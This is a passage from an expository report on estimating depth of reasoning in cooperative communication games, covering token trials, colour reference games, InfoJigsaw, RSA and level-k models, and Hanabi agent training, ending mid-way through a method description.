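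In the inversion trial, both players can see that there are two bananas, one token and two axes. If they could talk beforehand, they would agree on a rule that finds both bananas. Six rules would work, because there are six ways to match the token's three possible positions one-to-one with the scorpion's. For example, the speaker could put the token one box to the right of the scorpion, wrapping around from the last box to the first. But "mark the scorpion" is simpler and harder to get wrong, so both players can expect that they would have chosen it.

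With only one ax, the pair can get only one banana, so there is no longer a reason to mark the scorpion, and "mark a banana" is the natural choice. The wall keeps the listener from knowing whether there are one or two bananas, so a token that sometimes means "open" and sometimes "avoid" would be useless. Always marking a banana still guarantees the pair one banana.

The theory depends on common ground, meaning things that both people know, know that the other knows, and so on. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* (Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan, 2022) gives the example of an author who hands someone a copy of a new book. A friend has already whispered to the recipient that the author is giving copies away. The recipient therefore knows the book is a gift, but thanking the author and keeping it would still be presumptuous before the author makes this clear, because the whisper isn't common ground.

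The wall affected speakers' choices, but many speakers followed common ground less closely than this account predicts. Misyak and colleagues argue that if people reasoned only from their own position, speakers would have used their private knowledge of the number of bananas on wall trials. In live play, speakers marked the scorpion on 48 percent of those trials, as someone using that knowledge would. They may have carried the habit over from inversion trials, since the rate was only 23 percent without feedback.

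This explanation also relies heavily on simplicity. Virtual bargaining works only if both players find the same rule natural, and Chater accepts that a general theory of how people reach agreements may be as hard to build as a theory of human intelligence.

### A ladder for the same trials

Chater and colleagues object that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models don't explain coordination. A player who tries to do what their partner expects has to work out that expectation, which is no easier than deciding what to do. If a rule of thumb supplies the answer, then the rule explains the coordination. Both players could apply it directly, and the models don't explain where it came from.

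How far this is true of the tokens depends on how level-0 speakers are assumed to behave. If a level-0 speaker puts the token on a random box, a level-1 listener learns nothing from it. A level-2 speaker then has no reason to prefer any box, and higher levels do no better.

Suppose a level-0 listener opens whichever box has a token on it. On an inversion trial, the level-1 speaker marks a banana, the level-2 listener opens the marked box, and the level-3 speaker marks a banana again. The pair can be sure of only one banana, because the second ax would be equally likely to open the box with the other banana or the one with the scorpion. Adding noise, as the RSA model does, doesn't change this, because the marked box is still the listener's best choice.

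A less obvious level 0 does produce the inversion. Suppose the level-0 speaker first decides which kind of thing to mark, choosing a banana 60 percent of the time and a scorpion 40 percent, whatever is in the boxes. When there are two bananas, the marked box holds a banana 60 percent of the time. Each unmarked box always holds a banana if the token is on the scorpion, and does so half the time if the token is on a banana, for an overall chance of 70 percent (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5). The level-1 listener therefore opens the two unmarked boxes, and the level-2 speaker, expecting this, always marks the scorpion.

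When there is only one banana, the marked box still holds it 60 percent of the time, but each unmarked box only 20 percent. The listener opens the marked box, so the level-2 speaker marks the banana. A listener behind the wall can't tell which case applies and averages the 70 and 20 percent to get 45 percent for an unmarked box. The marked box is again the better choice, so the speaker marks a banana. Any level-0 speaker who marks the scorpion between a third and a half of the time leads to the same choices.

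| Trial | What most speakers did | Ladder from a listener who opens marked boxes | Ladder from the 60/40 speaker | Virtual bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One banana, one token | Marked the banana | Banana | Banana | Banana |
| Inversion | Marked the scorpion | Banana | Scorpion | Scorpion |
| Wall | Evenly split in live play, mostly a banana without feedback | Banana | Banana | Banana |
| One ax | Marked a banana | Banana | Scorpion | Banana |

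This ladder answers part of the objection. Its level-0 speaker usually marks a banana on inversion trials, while its level-2 speaker never does, so the levels help explain the result, and players couldn't get it by applying the starting rule directly. But the ladder makes the wrong prediction on one-ax trials. Its listener still prefers an unmarked box there, so its speaker should mark the scorpion, but actual speakers marked a banana about two-thirds of the time.

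Salience, which drew people to the one mitt among the boots in the coloured-shapes game, is another possible starting point. A level-0 speaker who marks whatever stands out would mark a lone scorpion among bananas and a lone banana among scorpions. A listener who can see the shadows would interpret both correctly. If a wall hid the shadows, every box would seem equally likely to hold a banana, and the token would give the listener no information. A level-k model that starts from salience also wrongly predicts that speakers will mark the scorpion when there is one ax.

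Both starting points are chosen to fit the results. To test them, researchers could ask people to place a token on one of the boxes without a partner to think about. If nearly everyone marked a banana even when there were two, the 60/40 ladder would fail. Players almost always marked the banana when there was only one, which hints that people might do this, although those players did have a partner to think about.

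### Doing one's part in a team

When partners have different interests, virtual bargaining must settle who gets what. In another example from Chater and colleagues, two people reach a restaurant table with one seat facing the sea, a seat opposite it with no view, and two side seats with a partial view. Acquaintances who want to make a good impression take the side seats, whereas a new employee leaves the best seat to the chief executive. In each case, both people can guess how a negotiation would end. In the token game, both players want the same outcome, so they would only need to negotiate which rule is best for the pair.

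Virtual bargaining then reduces to team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed to explain how people coordinate. Suppose two players each press a button marked High or Low. They get £2 each if both press High, £1 each if both press Low, and nothing if they differ. Both pressing High and both pressing Low are Nash equilibria. As Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014) note in *Explaining strategic coordination*, orthodox game theory gives players no reason to do their part in the outcome that is obviously best for both. A team reasoner presses High because that is best for the pair.

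However, this game can't distinguish team reasoning from level-k reasoning. A level-1 player who expects a random partner also presses High, since it pays £1 on average and Low pays 50p. A game with three options, in which the players win only if they choose the same one, can distinguish them. Two of the options look identical and pay each player £10 for a match, while the third looks different and pays £9. A level-1 player who expects a random partner picks one of the £10 options, and so does every higher level. Because the players can't tell those two options apart, they match half the time and average £5 each. Team reasoners both choose the third option and get £9 each every time.

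People's first inclinations give another way to compare the theories. If two players must pick the same word from "chocolate", "vanilla", "strawberry" and "turnip", and most people like chocolate best, a player who predicts a partner's first inclination will pick "chocolate". A team might do better with "turnip", the word that stands out.

Bardsley and colleagues tested the two theories against each other in this form, with the cognitive hierarchy explaining coordination by shared beliefs about what attracts people before they reason. Their two experiments supported different theories, and after also examining questionnaire answers, they concluded that how players reason depends on the context of the decision. Neither theory therefore explains all coordination games, and either could plausibly explain the token game.

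### Sharing the cost of a clue

Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, built a model in which partners plan jointly and reason about clues. Each partner imagines a single "we" directing them both, and interprets a clue by working out what that "we" would want done.

The simulated game takes place on a grid with two to nine coloured shapes, and only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker can walk to the target, name one feature such as "red" without losing points, or give up. If the speaker names a feature, the listener can then walk to a shape. Reaching the target earns both players 8 points, and every step loses both of them 1 point. With six or more shapes, any clue fits at least two.

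Stacy and colleagues counted only rounds in which the best plan was for the listener to fetch the target. With nine shapes, their joint model earned 71.5 percent of what two players with perfect information would earn. An RSA model that could also walk earned 3.7 percent, mostly because its speaker rated clues as too ambiguous to be worth sending. A model that divided the work by cost but interpreted clues literally earned 19.4 percent. The joint model beat both even with the shallowest reasoning, and deeper recursion could improve it further.

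The RSA speaker in this comparison was at a disadvantage because its listener ignored the effort of walking when interpreting a clue, although the speaker considered that effort when deciding whether to send one. A better listener would reason that the speaker would have walked to a nearby target, so a request probably concerns a distant one. This is an ordinary level-2 inference, and young children seem to make a similar one. Stacy and colleagues cite a study in which an adult asked toddlers for one of two identical objects, one close to the adult and one farther away. The toddlers fetched the far one more often when the adult's hands were free, presumably because the adult could have reached the near one without help.

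Yun, Stacy and Gao (2025), in *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, studied people choosing ambiguous signals in a cooperative grid task. The participants' choices supported the idea that people reason about joint utility, the combined costs and rewards of both players. This is better evidence than the simulations, which show only that a strategy would work. But a level-k player can also care about the pair's total payoff, so the result leaves open whether people choose by reasoning through levels or by asking what "we" should do.

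### A test with private knowledge

The accounts make different predictions when both players know something that isn't common ground. Suppose the wall hides the shadows, but the listener receives a private note revealing that there are two bananas. The speaker learns about the note without the listener knowing. In the 60/40 ladder, the listener now prefers the unmarked boxes, so the speaker should mark the scorpion. In virtual bargaining, the number of bananas still isn't common ground, so the speaker should mark a banana, as on an ordinary wall trial.

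None of the 16 kinds of trial in the token experiments includes this situation, because the listener either sees the shadows openly or doesn't see them at all. The test would need ordinary wall trials for comparison, since many speakers marked the scorpion even when the listener didn't know how many bananas there were. It would also need many trials from each person, because differences between speakers in the second experiment suggest that some people may reason one way and some the other.

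## Colour descriptions and InfoJigsaw: estimating depth of reasoning from recorded games

Researchers designed the token trials and the coloured-shapes displays so that different kinds of reasoning would lead to different choices. Recorded conversations are not designed this way, so speakers at several levels may use the same words, but the records are much larger. A modeller can calculate how probable each level makes every recorded choice, then find the mixture of levels that makes the whole record most probable.

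### One colour, two names

Several groups have used the game records from *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017). The researchers paired people online and showed both partners the same three colour patches in different orders. The speaker saw which patch was the target and could type any description into a chat box. The listener could reply before clicking on a patch. After exclusions, the data cover 948 games of up to 50 rounds, with 53,365 messages from speakers.

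In "far" rounds all three colours were clearly different, in "split" rounds one of the other patches resembled the target, and in "close" rounds all three were similar. Speakers worked harder when the colours were harder to tell apart:

| | Far | Split | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener clicked the right patch | 97% | 90% | 83% |
| Words per message | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Comparatives, such as "darker" | 1.7% | 14.2% | 12.8% |
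| Superlatives, such as "the bluest" | 2.2% | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| Messages with "not" | 2.8% | 10.0% | 12.9% |

Speakers also chose a colour's name based on the other patches in the round. Most people would call one patch in the data purple if they saw it alone, but a speaker called it "blue" in a round where another patch was even more likely to be called "purple".

A level-1 speaker would choose a word that separates the patches, after imagining a literal listener who hears "purple" and clicks on the wrong patch. But a speaker could make the same choice just by looking for such a word, without thinking about the listener, as in Connector, the word game with two targets.

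### What one round of recursion adds

Monroe and colleagues first used the data to build better artificial listeners. They trained one neural network as a literal listener, which turns a description into a region of colour space, and another as a speaker, which takes all three patches as input and produces descriptions. They then applied the RSA equations to the trained listener. Since people can describe a colour in endless ways, the model compares the actual description with only a few alternatives, which the trained speaker produces for each patch.

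In one round, the patches were an ordinary blue, a bright cyan and a purplish brown, and the speaker said "blue" for the ordinary blue. The literal listener gave the cyan a probability of 91 percent. But the alternative descriptions of the ordinary blue, "true blue" and "light blue", also led this listener to choose the cyan, whereas a speaker who meant the cyan had several descriptions that worked. The modelled speaker therefore says "blue" 41 percent of the time for the ordinary blue and 19 percent of the time for the cyan. The level-2 listener gives the ordinary blue a probability of 41 / (41 + 19), or 68 percent, and chooses correctly.

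Such rescues were either rare or offset by losses in other rounds. The literal listener was right in 83.3 percent of development rounds, the level-2 listener in 84.0 percent, and people in 90.4 percent. Blending the literal listener with one derived from the trained speaker helped more (84.7 percent), probably because the speaker network takes the other patches as input and the literal listener doesn't. On the final test, the full blend reached 87.0 percent, compared with 85.1 percent for the literal listener and 91.1 percent for people.

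A listener can also do well here without explicit recursion. Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution*, gave the recorded dialogues to openly available models that process images and text. The best, a version of Qwen2-VL, chose the right patch 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 90.0 percent for the original listeners. When each object was a grid of nine colours, it was right 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 92.7 percent for the listeners. Several weaker models failed on a single-patch round where the description "orange" also fit a second patch that the speaker would more naturally have called "red".

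### Sorting descriptions by strategy

McMahan and Stone (2020), in *Analyzing Speaker Strategy in Referential Communication*, asked what kind of reasoning lay behind each description. They started from a separate collection of more than a million labels that people had given to single colours. From these they estimated how well each description applies to a patch, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how available it is, meaning how readily people use it in general. Three model speakers combine these numbers in different ways:

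| Speaker | Score for a description |
|---|---|
| Linguistic | (how well it applies to the target − how well it applies to the closest rival) × availability |
| Cooperative | chance that a literal listener picks the target × availability |
| Conservative | (chance that a literal listener picks the target)^15 × how well it applies to the target × availability |

The linguistic speaker looks for a description that is true of the target and false of the rest. It never predicts the listener, so it is at level 0 even though it considers all three patches. The other two are level-1 speakers. The exponent of 15 acts as a very high rationality parameter, and the conservative speaker avoids any description a literal listener might misread.

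Suppose the target is a bright blue beside two dull blues. "Blue" applies to the three patches at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, "bright blue" applies at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and "blue" is three times as available. The linguistic speaker scores "blue" at 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and "bright blue" at 0.7, and says "blue" 46 percent of the time. For the cooperative speaker the scores are (0.9 / 2.2) × 3 = 1.23 and 0.8, so it says "blue" 61 percent of the time. The conservative speaker almost never says it. (McMahan and Stone's cooperative speaker also has a correction that discourages false descriptions, which this example leaves out.)

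In a real round of this kind, the speaker said "blue", which had a probability of 0.67 under the fitted cooperative model and 0.24 under the linguistic model. In another, the speaker said "bright green" where "green" would probably have been enough. That description had a probability of 0.65 under the linguistic model and 0.18 under the cooperative model.

McMahan and Stone estimated how common the strategies are with expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for sorting data into hidden types:

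1. Guess what share of descriptions each strategy produces.
2. For every description, multiply each strategy's share by the probability it gives that description, and divide by the total. The result is the probability that this strategy produced it.
3. Replace each share with the average of these probabilities over all descriptions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares settle.

If the linguistic and cooperative strategies were the only two and started with equal shares, "bright green" would have a 78 percent probability of coming from the linguistic strategy (0.65 / 0.83), and "blue" a 74 percent probability of coming from the cooperative one (0.67 / 0.91).

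The analysis used 23,801 descriptions from rounds with a single message. The shares came out at 46 percent cooperative, 33 percent linguistic and 19 percent conservative, with about 1 percent for two random speakers. These shares look odd beside a simple count of which strategy best predicted each description in the test data. The last three columns show how often the listener clicked on the right patch:

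| Best-predicting strategy | Descriptions | Far | Split | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5,064 | 99.5% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| Linguistic | 2,437 | 98.2% | 92.9% | 87.4% |
| Cooperative | 582 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 75.5% |
| Description fits another patch at least as well as the target | 518 | 44.1% | 56.8% | 58.5% |

The cooperative strategy has the largest share, 46 percent, but makes the best prediction for only 7 percent of descriptions, or at most 13 percent if it gets all of the last row. It spreads its probability over many descriptions, so it rarely predicts best, but the mixture needs it to cover unusual descriptions that the other strategies almost rule out. McMahan and Stone warn that the shares are very sensitive to such cases, and 46 percent is a poor estimate of how often people reason cooperatively.

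The inferred strategy predicts success. But the conservative speaker wins when a common, unmistakable description exists, and those rounds would be easy for anyone. The lower success of cooperative descriptions may therefore come from the colours and have little to do with how the speaker reasoned. In the last row, the speaker and listener probably disagreed about what the words meant, which deeper recursion would not fix.

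A single type of speaker also does nearly as well as the mixture. McMahan and Stone measured fit by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely descriptions that would be as hard to predict, so lower is better. On the test data, the mixture scored 11.3, a conservative speaker with an exponent of 2 in place of 15 scored 11.8, and the cooperative speaker scored 12.5. The mixture assigns a strategy to each description, so it doesn't show whether any particular person favours one.

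### Treating the number of steps as hidden

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) estimated depth directly. They assume that a player runs a reasoning procedure for some number of steps and then stops, and they treat this number, the player's inference budget, as a hidden quantity. In the colour game, a step is one round of RSA. A speaker with a budget of 0 is literal, one with a budget of 1 is level-1, and one with a budget of 2 is level-3, responding to a level-2 listener.

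The method works like this:

1. Sort the rounds into groups, either by difficulty or by the success rate of the pair.
2. Guess how common each budget is in each group.
3. For every recorded description, start from the literal listener and run the recursion, keeping the probability that a speaker would give that description after 0 rounds, 1 round, and so on.
4. Average these probabilities, weighting each by how common its budget is in the group.
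5. Adjust the literal listener and the budget shares together so that the recorded descriptions become more probable, and return to step 3.

Step 4 uses the formula P(u | t) = Σ p(β | group) × S_β(u | t), where u is the description, t the target, β the budget and S_β the speaker who reasons for β rounds. If a literal speaker would give a description with probability 0.1 and a level-1 speaker with probability 0.4, and the two are equally common in the group, the description has a probability of 0.25, and the chance that a level-1 speaker produced it is 80 percent. Each round builds on the one before, so computing every depth takes no longer than computing the deepest.

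Jacob and colleagues grouped the rounds by difficulty and estimated that speakers were at level 0 in the easy and medium rounds and above level 0 only in the hardest. They also ranked the pairs by success and split them into six groups. They estimated that the speakers in the least successful pairs were entirely literal, and that those in the stronger pairs were a mixture of literal and pragmatic speakers.

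Despite the first result, people may still be reasoning when the colours are easy. The data can show depth of reasoning only when different depths lead to different answers, and if the target is the only green patch, a literal speaker and a pragmatic speaker both say "green".

The second result shows that depth and success are correlated, but it doesn't show that depth can predict success, because the groups were sorted by success before the method estimated their depth. A proper test would estimate each pair's depth from the first half of its game and use it to predict the pair's success in the second. Careless typing or an unusual sense of colour could explain the correlation, since either could make a pair fail often and make its descriptions look less pragmatic. General reasoning ability is another possible explanation, given the link between Raven's Matrices and reference games. *Modeling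 individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) reviews evidence that people with higher Raven's scores also draw more pragmatic inferences from short stories about everyday events.

The estimated budgets hardly improved predictions. Jacob and colleagues compared them with a standard RSA model that fixes the depth at one round and lets the rationality parameter vary between groups instead:

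| Model | Predicting the speaker's target | Predicting the listener's click |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| One round for everyone | 83.0% | 81.8% |
| Rationality varies with success | 83.9% | 82.3% |
| Depth varies with success | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| Rationality varies with difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Depth varies with difficulty | 82.7% | 82.1% |

When predicting the speaker's target, all the models score within about a point and a half of one another, and the test set had only around 4,700 rounds. Reasoning helps somewhat more when predicting the listener's click, and the best model there lets the depth of reasoning vary with success.

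We should expect the near ties because extra depth and a higher rationality parameter (α) have similar effects. In the shapes display with two blue objects, three rounds of reasoning at α = 1 raise the probability of the blue square to 0.652, as does one round at α = 1.46. A choice consistent with deep reasoning may therefore come from shallow reasoning with a higher α.

Jacob and colleagues tested the general method on five simulated agents that searched a maze 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. It recovered these depths almost perfectly, while a model with varying noise could not distinguish the agents. But the maze agents followed the procedure that the method assumes, and search depth changes a route much more than a second round of RSA changes a colour word. The evidence that the colour estimates measure depth is weaker. In their favour, the estimates rose with difficulty and success in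 a sensible way, whereas the estimated rationality parameters showed no clear pattern.

### InfoJigsaw

A colour round usually ends after one message, whereas partners in InfoJigsaw exchange messages. Khani, Goodman and Liang (2018) introduced the game in *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games*. Both players see the colours, shapes and positions of the same six or so objects. Each object also has a letter and a digit, but one player sees only the letters and the other only the digits. Together they have to find the object with a particular combination, such as B2.

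The players take turns sending one or two English words. From the second turn on, either can end the game by clicking on an object, so both speak and listen. Khani and colleagues had 168 pairs play the same ten puzzles, and about three-quarters of the clicks were correct. Scores didn't improve with practice, as in Nedergaard and Smith's version of Password.

The literal meaning of a word in their model is weak. "Circle" means only that at least one circle has the letter or digit that the speaker is looking for. A player with the literal reading gives equal probability to every hidden state of the partner that fits the messages so far. A more sophisticated player updates this belief after each move by the partner:

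b_k(s) ∝ π_{k−1}(a | s) × b′_k(s).

Here s is a possible hidden state, a is the partner's latest move, and b′_k(s) is the belief before that move. π_{k−1}(a | s) is the probability that a level-(k−1) player in state s would have made the move. The player uses it to judge how likely the partner's move would have been in each possible state.

Khani and colleagues number levels differently from the scheme used so far, giving each player a single level for both speaking and listening. Their level-0 player interprets messages literally but chooses words by predicting how a literal partner will respond, so this player is a level-1 speaker in the earlier scheme. Their level-1 player interprets messages by reasoning about that speaker, and is a level-2 listener in the earlier scheme.

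#### Finding B2

One InfoJigsaw game has three objects in a column: a circle, a square and another circle. The goal is B2. The player who sees letters knows that the square and the bottom circle are Bs, and she says "square". The player who sees digits replies "circle", and she correctly clicks on the bottom circle.

After "circle", the letter player knows that at least one circle is a 2. She also knows that a B2 exists, so the square or the bottom circle must be a 2. Five hidden states remain. (The model doesn't use the fact that only one object is B2, which would remove two of them.) Taken literally, the message leaves all five equally likely. The last column works out what a partner who takes "square" literally, and so believes that the square is a B, would do in each state:

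| Objects that are 2s | Literal belief | Partner's best move after "square" |
|---|---|---|
| Both circles | 20% | Say "circle" |
| Bottom circle only | 20% | Click on the bottom circle, the only possible B2 |
| Square and top circle | 20% | Click on the square |
| Square and bottom circle | 20% | Click on the square |
| All three | 20% | Click on the square |

Only the first state leads to "circle", so the level-2 listener concludes that both circles are 2s and the square isn't. Since the bottom circle is the only circle with a B, it must be the goal. A literal listener would still be unsure, because the bottom circle is a 2 in four of the five states and the square is a 2 in three.

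The modelled players choose with some noise. If a partner said "circle" half the time in the first state and 2 percent of the time in each of the others, the first state would have a probability of 0.50 / 0.58, or 86 percent. Either way, a word that literally means "some circle" has come to mean "both circles, and not the square".

The letter player's first move shows planning. She mentioned only the square, though she could have tried to describe both of her Bs at once. She knew that if her partner didn't click on the square, she could turn to the bottom circle next.

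#### How much each part helps

Khani and colleagues tested the model on 1,259 of the 1,680 games, leaving out those with unusual words. They removed one part of the model at a time and measured how well the rest predicted people's moves. The log-likelihood column shows the average change per move. The last two columns show where the model ranked the person's actual move, so lower numbers are better.

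| Part removed | Log-likelihood | Rank, all moves | Rank, later moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| Pragmatics (literal listener) | −0.21 | 19.3 | 10.8 |
| Planning (looks one move ahead instead of two) | −0.05 | 17.2 | 11.6 |
| Inference (remembers only the last message) | better overall, −0.15 for later moves | 16.9 | 13.1 |

Over the whole game, pragmatics matters most. The full model makes a typical move about 23 percent more probable than the literal version does (a loss of 0.21), while planning adds about 5 percent. Remembering earlier messages helps only in longer games, and Khani and colleagues suspect that it adds noise in short ones.

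Later in the game the order is reversed. Measured by rank, removing pragmatics has little effect, and forgetting earlier messages worsens results the most. This may be because the literal meanings of several messages have already ruled out most states, leaving little to infer from the partner's choice of words.

This is good evidence that people read more into a message than its literal meaning, since the model has only four settings and Khani and colleagues did not train it on the games. It is weaker evidence about depth of reasoning, because they compared only the literal version with one step beyond it and gave everyone in the model the same level. There were also only ten puzzles, so a single puzzle that happens to reward pragmatic reading can have a large effect on the result.

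Later work has kept the game's structure and aimed to build better conversational systems. Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Rational Speech Act*, extend RSA to conversations where both partners hold private information. Their model maximises a version of the quantity G that Zaslavsky and colleagues showed RSA never lowers, and they tested it on reference games and on doctor-patient dialogues built from templates. *MT-PingEval* (2026) tests language models on private-information games, including one in which each player sees half of a chessboard. It calls a game "level-k interactive" if the players can reach a given score within k turns, so its levels count turns of conversation rather than depth of reasoning.

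### Learning from speakers at different levels

Nobody knows a player's true level in recorded games, but researchers can set it in simulations. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) paired listeners with speakers at levels 1 and 3 and measured the effects of mismatched levels. They number the levels the same way as this report.

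The game used pictures of coloured shapes, and speakers could name the colour, the shape or both, with a penalty for each word. The speakers followed the RSA equations exactly and knew what every word meant, while the listeners were neural networks that had to learn the meanings by playing. Level-3 speakers expect a listener who reasons about alternatives, so they use fewer words. With four other pictures on display, they averaged 1.09 words per message, compared with 1.24 for level-1 speakers.

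In the first experiment, a listener learned the words as a literal listener in the easiest setting, where it was right 91.2 percent of the time. Naszádi and colleagues then tested the same listener on harder displays, with and without an added layer of reasoning:

| Listener | With a level-1 speaker | With a level-3 speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Level 2 | 85.6% | 81.2% |

The literal listener is mismatched with the level-3 speaker, who relies on inferences that this listener doesn't make. With that speaker, it did 0.7 percentage points worse than the level-2 listener. The level-2 listener lost nothing with a level-1 speaker, which makes sense because that is the speaker it expects. Most of the difference between the columns comes from message length. The listeners hadn't learned every word perfectly, and a second word helped make up for this. The level-2 listener did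 4.4 points better with the wordier level-1 speaker than with the level-3 speaker, even though the level-3 speaker chose its messages for a level-2 listener.

The second experiment varied the speaker during learning. After training, every listener faced a level-1 speaker:

| Learner | Learned from a level-1 speaker | Learned from a level-3 speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| Level 2 | 84.8% | 83.2% |

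Both kinds of learner scored 1.6 points lower when they learned from the terser speaker. Learners who reasoned about the speaker while learning scored 4.1 points higher than those who did not, whichever speaker taught them. A learner who takes a terse message literally gets too little information and may learn the wrong meaning for a word. In a further comparison, a level-2 learner taught by a level-3 speaker did as well as a literal learner taught by a level-1 speaker, so reasoning could make up for a difficult teacher.

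These losses are small partly because the levels behaved so similarly. With a rationality parameter of 1, neither speaker relies heavily on inference, and even the level-3 speaker sometimes names both features. The simulations also leave out level-0 speakers, the partners who most badly misled the level-2 listener in the LION, TIGER and SNAKE example.

*Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2026) trained artificial speakers and listeners on the successful one-word rounds of the colour data, then let them practise together. They communicated well, but their colour words came to cover oddly shaped regions of colour space, unlike human colour categories. Speakers who practised with many listeners kept more natural categories than those with a single partner.

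### People facing a literal speaker

People adjust to a partner's apparent level. In *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg had people interpret ambiguous messages that supposedly came from either an adult or a four-year-old. One display showed a red square, a red triangle and a third object, and the speaker could say "red" or "triangle" but had no message for "square". On hearing "red", people were much more likely to favour the square if they thought the speaker was an adult.

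Mayn and colleagues model this with a weight λ, the listener's confidence that the speaker is pragmatic. Both literal and perfectly pragmatic speakers say "red" when they mean the square. When they mean the triangle, a literal speaker says "red" half the time and a perfectly pragmatic one never does. The probability that a speaker who says "red" means the square is therefore 1 / (1 + (1 − λ)/2), which is 1 when λ is 1, 0.8 when λ is 0.5 and 2/3 when λ is 0. Even a listener who is sure that the child picks true messages at random should favour the square two to one.

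That also means a mismatch may not show up in people's choices. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues had 96 people play as listeners with both a literal and a pragmatic speaker, and revealed the right answer after every trial. People mostly chose the pragmatic answer with both speakers. It was right every time with the pragmatic speaker and only two-thirds of the time with the literal one, but it was still the best choice available. Listeners' confidence fell as they played with the literal speaker and rose with the pragmatic one. A method that estimates depth from choices alone would miss this learning.

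But few people work out the two-to-one odds. In *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, Mayn, Duff and colleagues told listeners that the speaker was a simple program that chose any true message at random. The listeners divided 100 points among the objects. Of the 79 people in the analysis, only one gave answers close to 67 for the right object in the first block of trials, and most split their points evenly between the two candidates. Some then practised listing every message the program could have sent for each object. They did this almost perfectly but still split their points evenly.

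A level-0 listener would give an even split, but these people had just learned how the program chose its messages, and many may have taken that into account without seeing that the number of available messages matters. Every RSA listener above level 0 accounts for that number automatically. A model that infers depth from such answers would therefore classify someone who thinks about the speaker but gets the probabilities wrong as someone who doesn't think about the speaker at all.

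## Hanabi: training agents level by level

In the card game Hanabi, researchers can build artificial players that reason at known levels and pair them with each other and with unfamiliar partners. With recorded games, researchers have to infer how deeply each player reasoned.

### The rules and the unspoken part of a hint

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds, so a perfect score is 25. In the two-player game, each player sees the partner's five cards but not their own.

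On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Play a card. If its colour needs that card next, it joins the stack. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which earns the team a hint token.
- Spend a hint token to name one colour or one rank and point out every matching card in the partner's hand.

The team starts with eight clue tokens and can earn one by playing a 5. In most research, a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

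Suppose the team has played only the red 1 and the red 2, and the listener has just drawn the red 3. The speaker points to it and says "3". Two of the ten 3s in the deck are red, so a literal listener who ignores the other visible cards sees a 20 percent chance that this one is playable and keeps it. Saying "red" would hardly help, because only two of the eight remaining red cards are 3s. A pragmatic listener asks why the speaker spent a token on this card now, concludes it must be playable, and plays it.

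This works only if the speaker also uses hints to mean "play this". Another pair could just as well use rank hints to mean "keep this".

### Private codes

Researchers usually train Hanabi agents by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network plays many games and adjusts itself to raise its score. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. Its self-play score measures how well it plays with those copies, and its cross-play score how well it plays with agents that trained separately.

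Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with each other. One agent named a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Any code works in self-play as long as both copies use it, so each training run settles on its own code.

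Hu and colleagues use "zero-shot coordination" to mean the ability to play well with a separately trained partner at the first meeting. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two trained separately match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that stands out, like the £9 option in the earlier matching game.

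Other-Play discourages private codes by shuffling the colours separately for each player during training. A code that depends on a particular colour then fails, because the partner sees a different one. The cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. But shuffling can't remove every private code. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

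### The first attempts at a ladder

Training agents level by level is another way to avoid private codes. If level 0 picks legal moves at random, its hints carry no hidden message, and a level-1 agent can learn only their literal content. Each higher level follows from the one below, so two research groups that start from the same random player should in principle arrive at the same level-5 agent without coordinating.

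The argument has a gap, because a best response isn't always unique. A random partner ignores hints, so a level-1 agent gains nothing by hinting "red" rather than "3" when it only needs to use up a turn. It may pick up an arbitrary habit in training, which level 2 then learns to interpret. The problem is clearer in the lever game, where no level above 0 would choose the tenth lever.

Before settling on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues tried training Hanabi agents level by level, with poor results. They trained a cognitive hierarchy for five levels, and level 5 scored 7.22 in self-play and 2.04 in cross-play. They also trained plain level-k agents for ten levels. The cross-play score fluctuated, reaching 6.87 at level 9 and dropping to 2.05 at level 10. Five levels of the cognitive hierarchy took several days to train, while Other-Play agents reached 23 points in self-play in under 20 hours.

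### Training all the levels at once

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got much better results by changing the order of training. Their method works like this:

1. Fix level 0 as a player that picks legal moves at random.
2. Create untrained networks for levels 1 to 5 and store copies on a central server.
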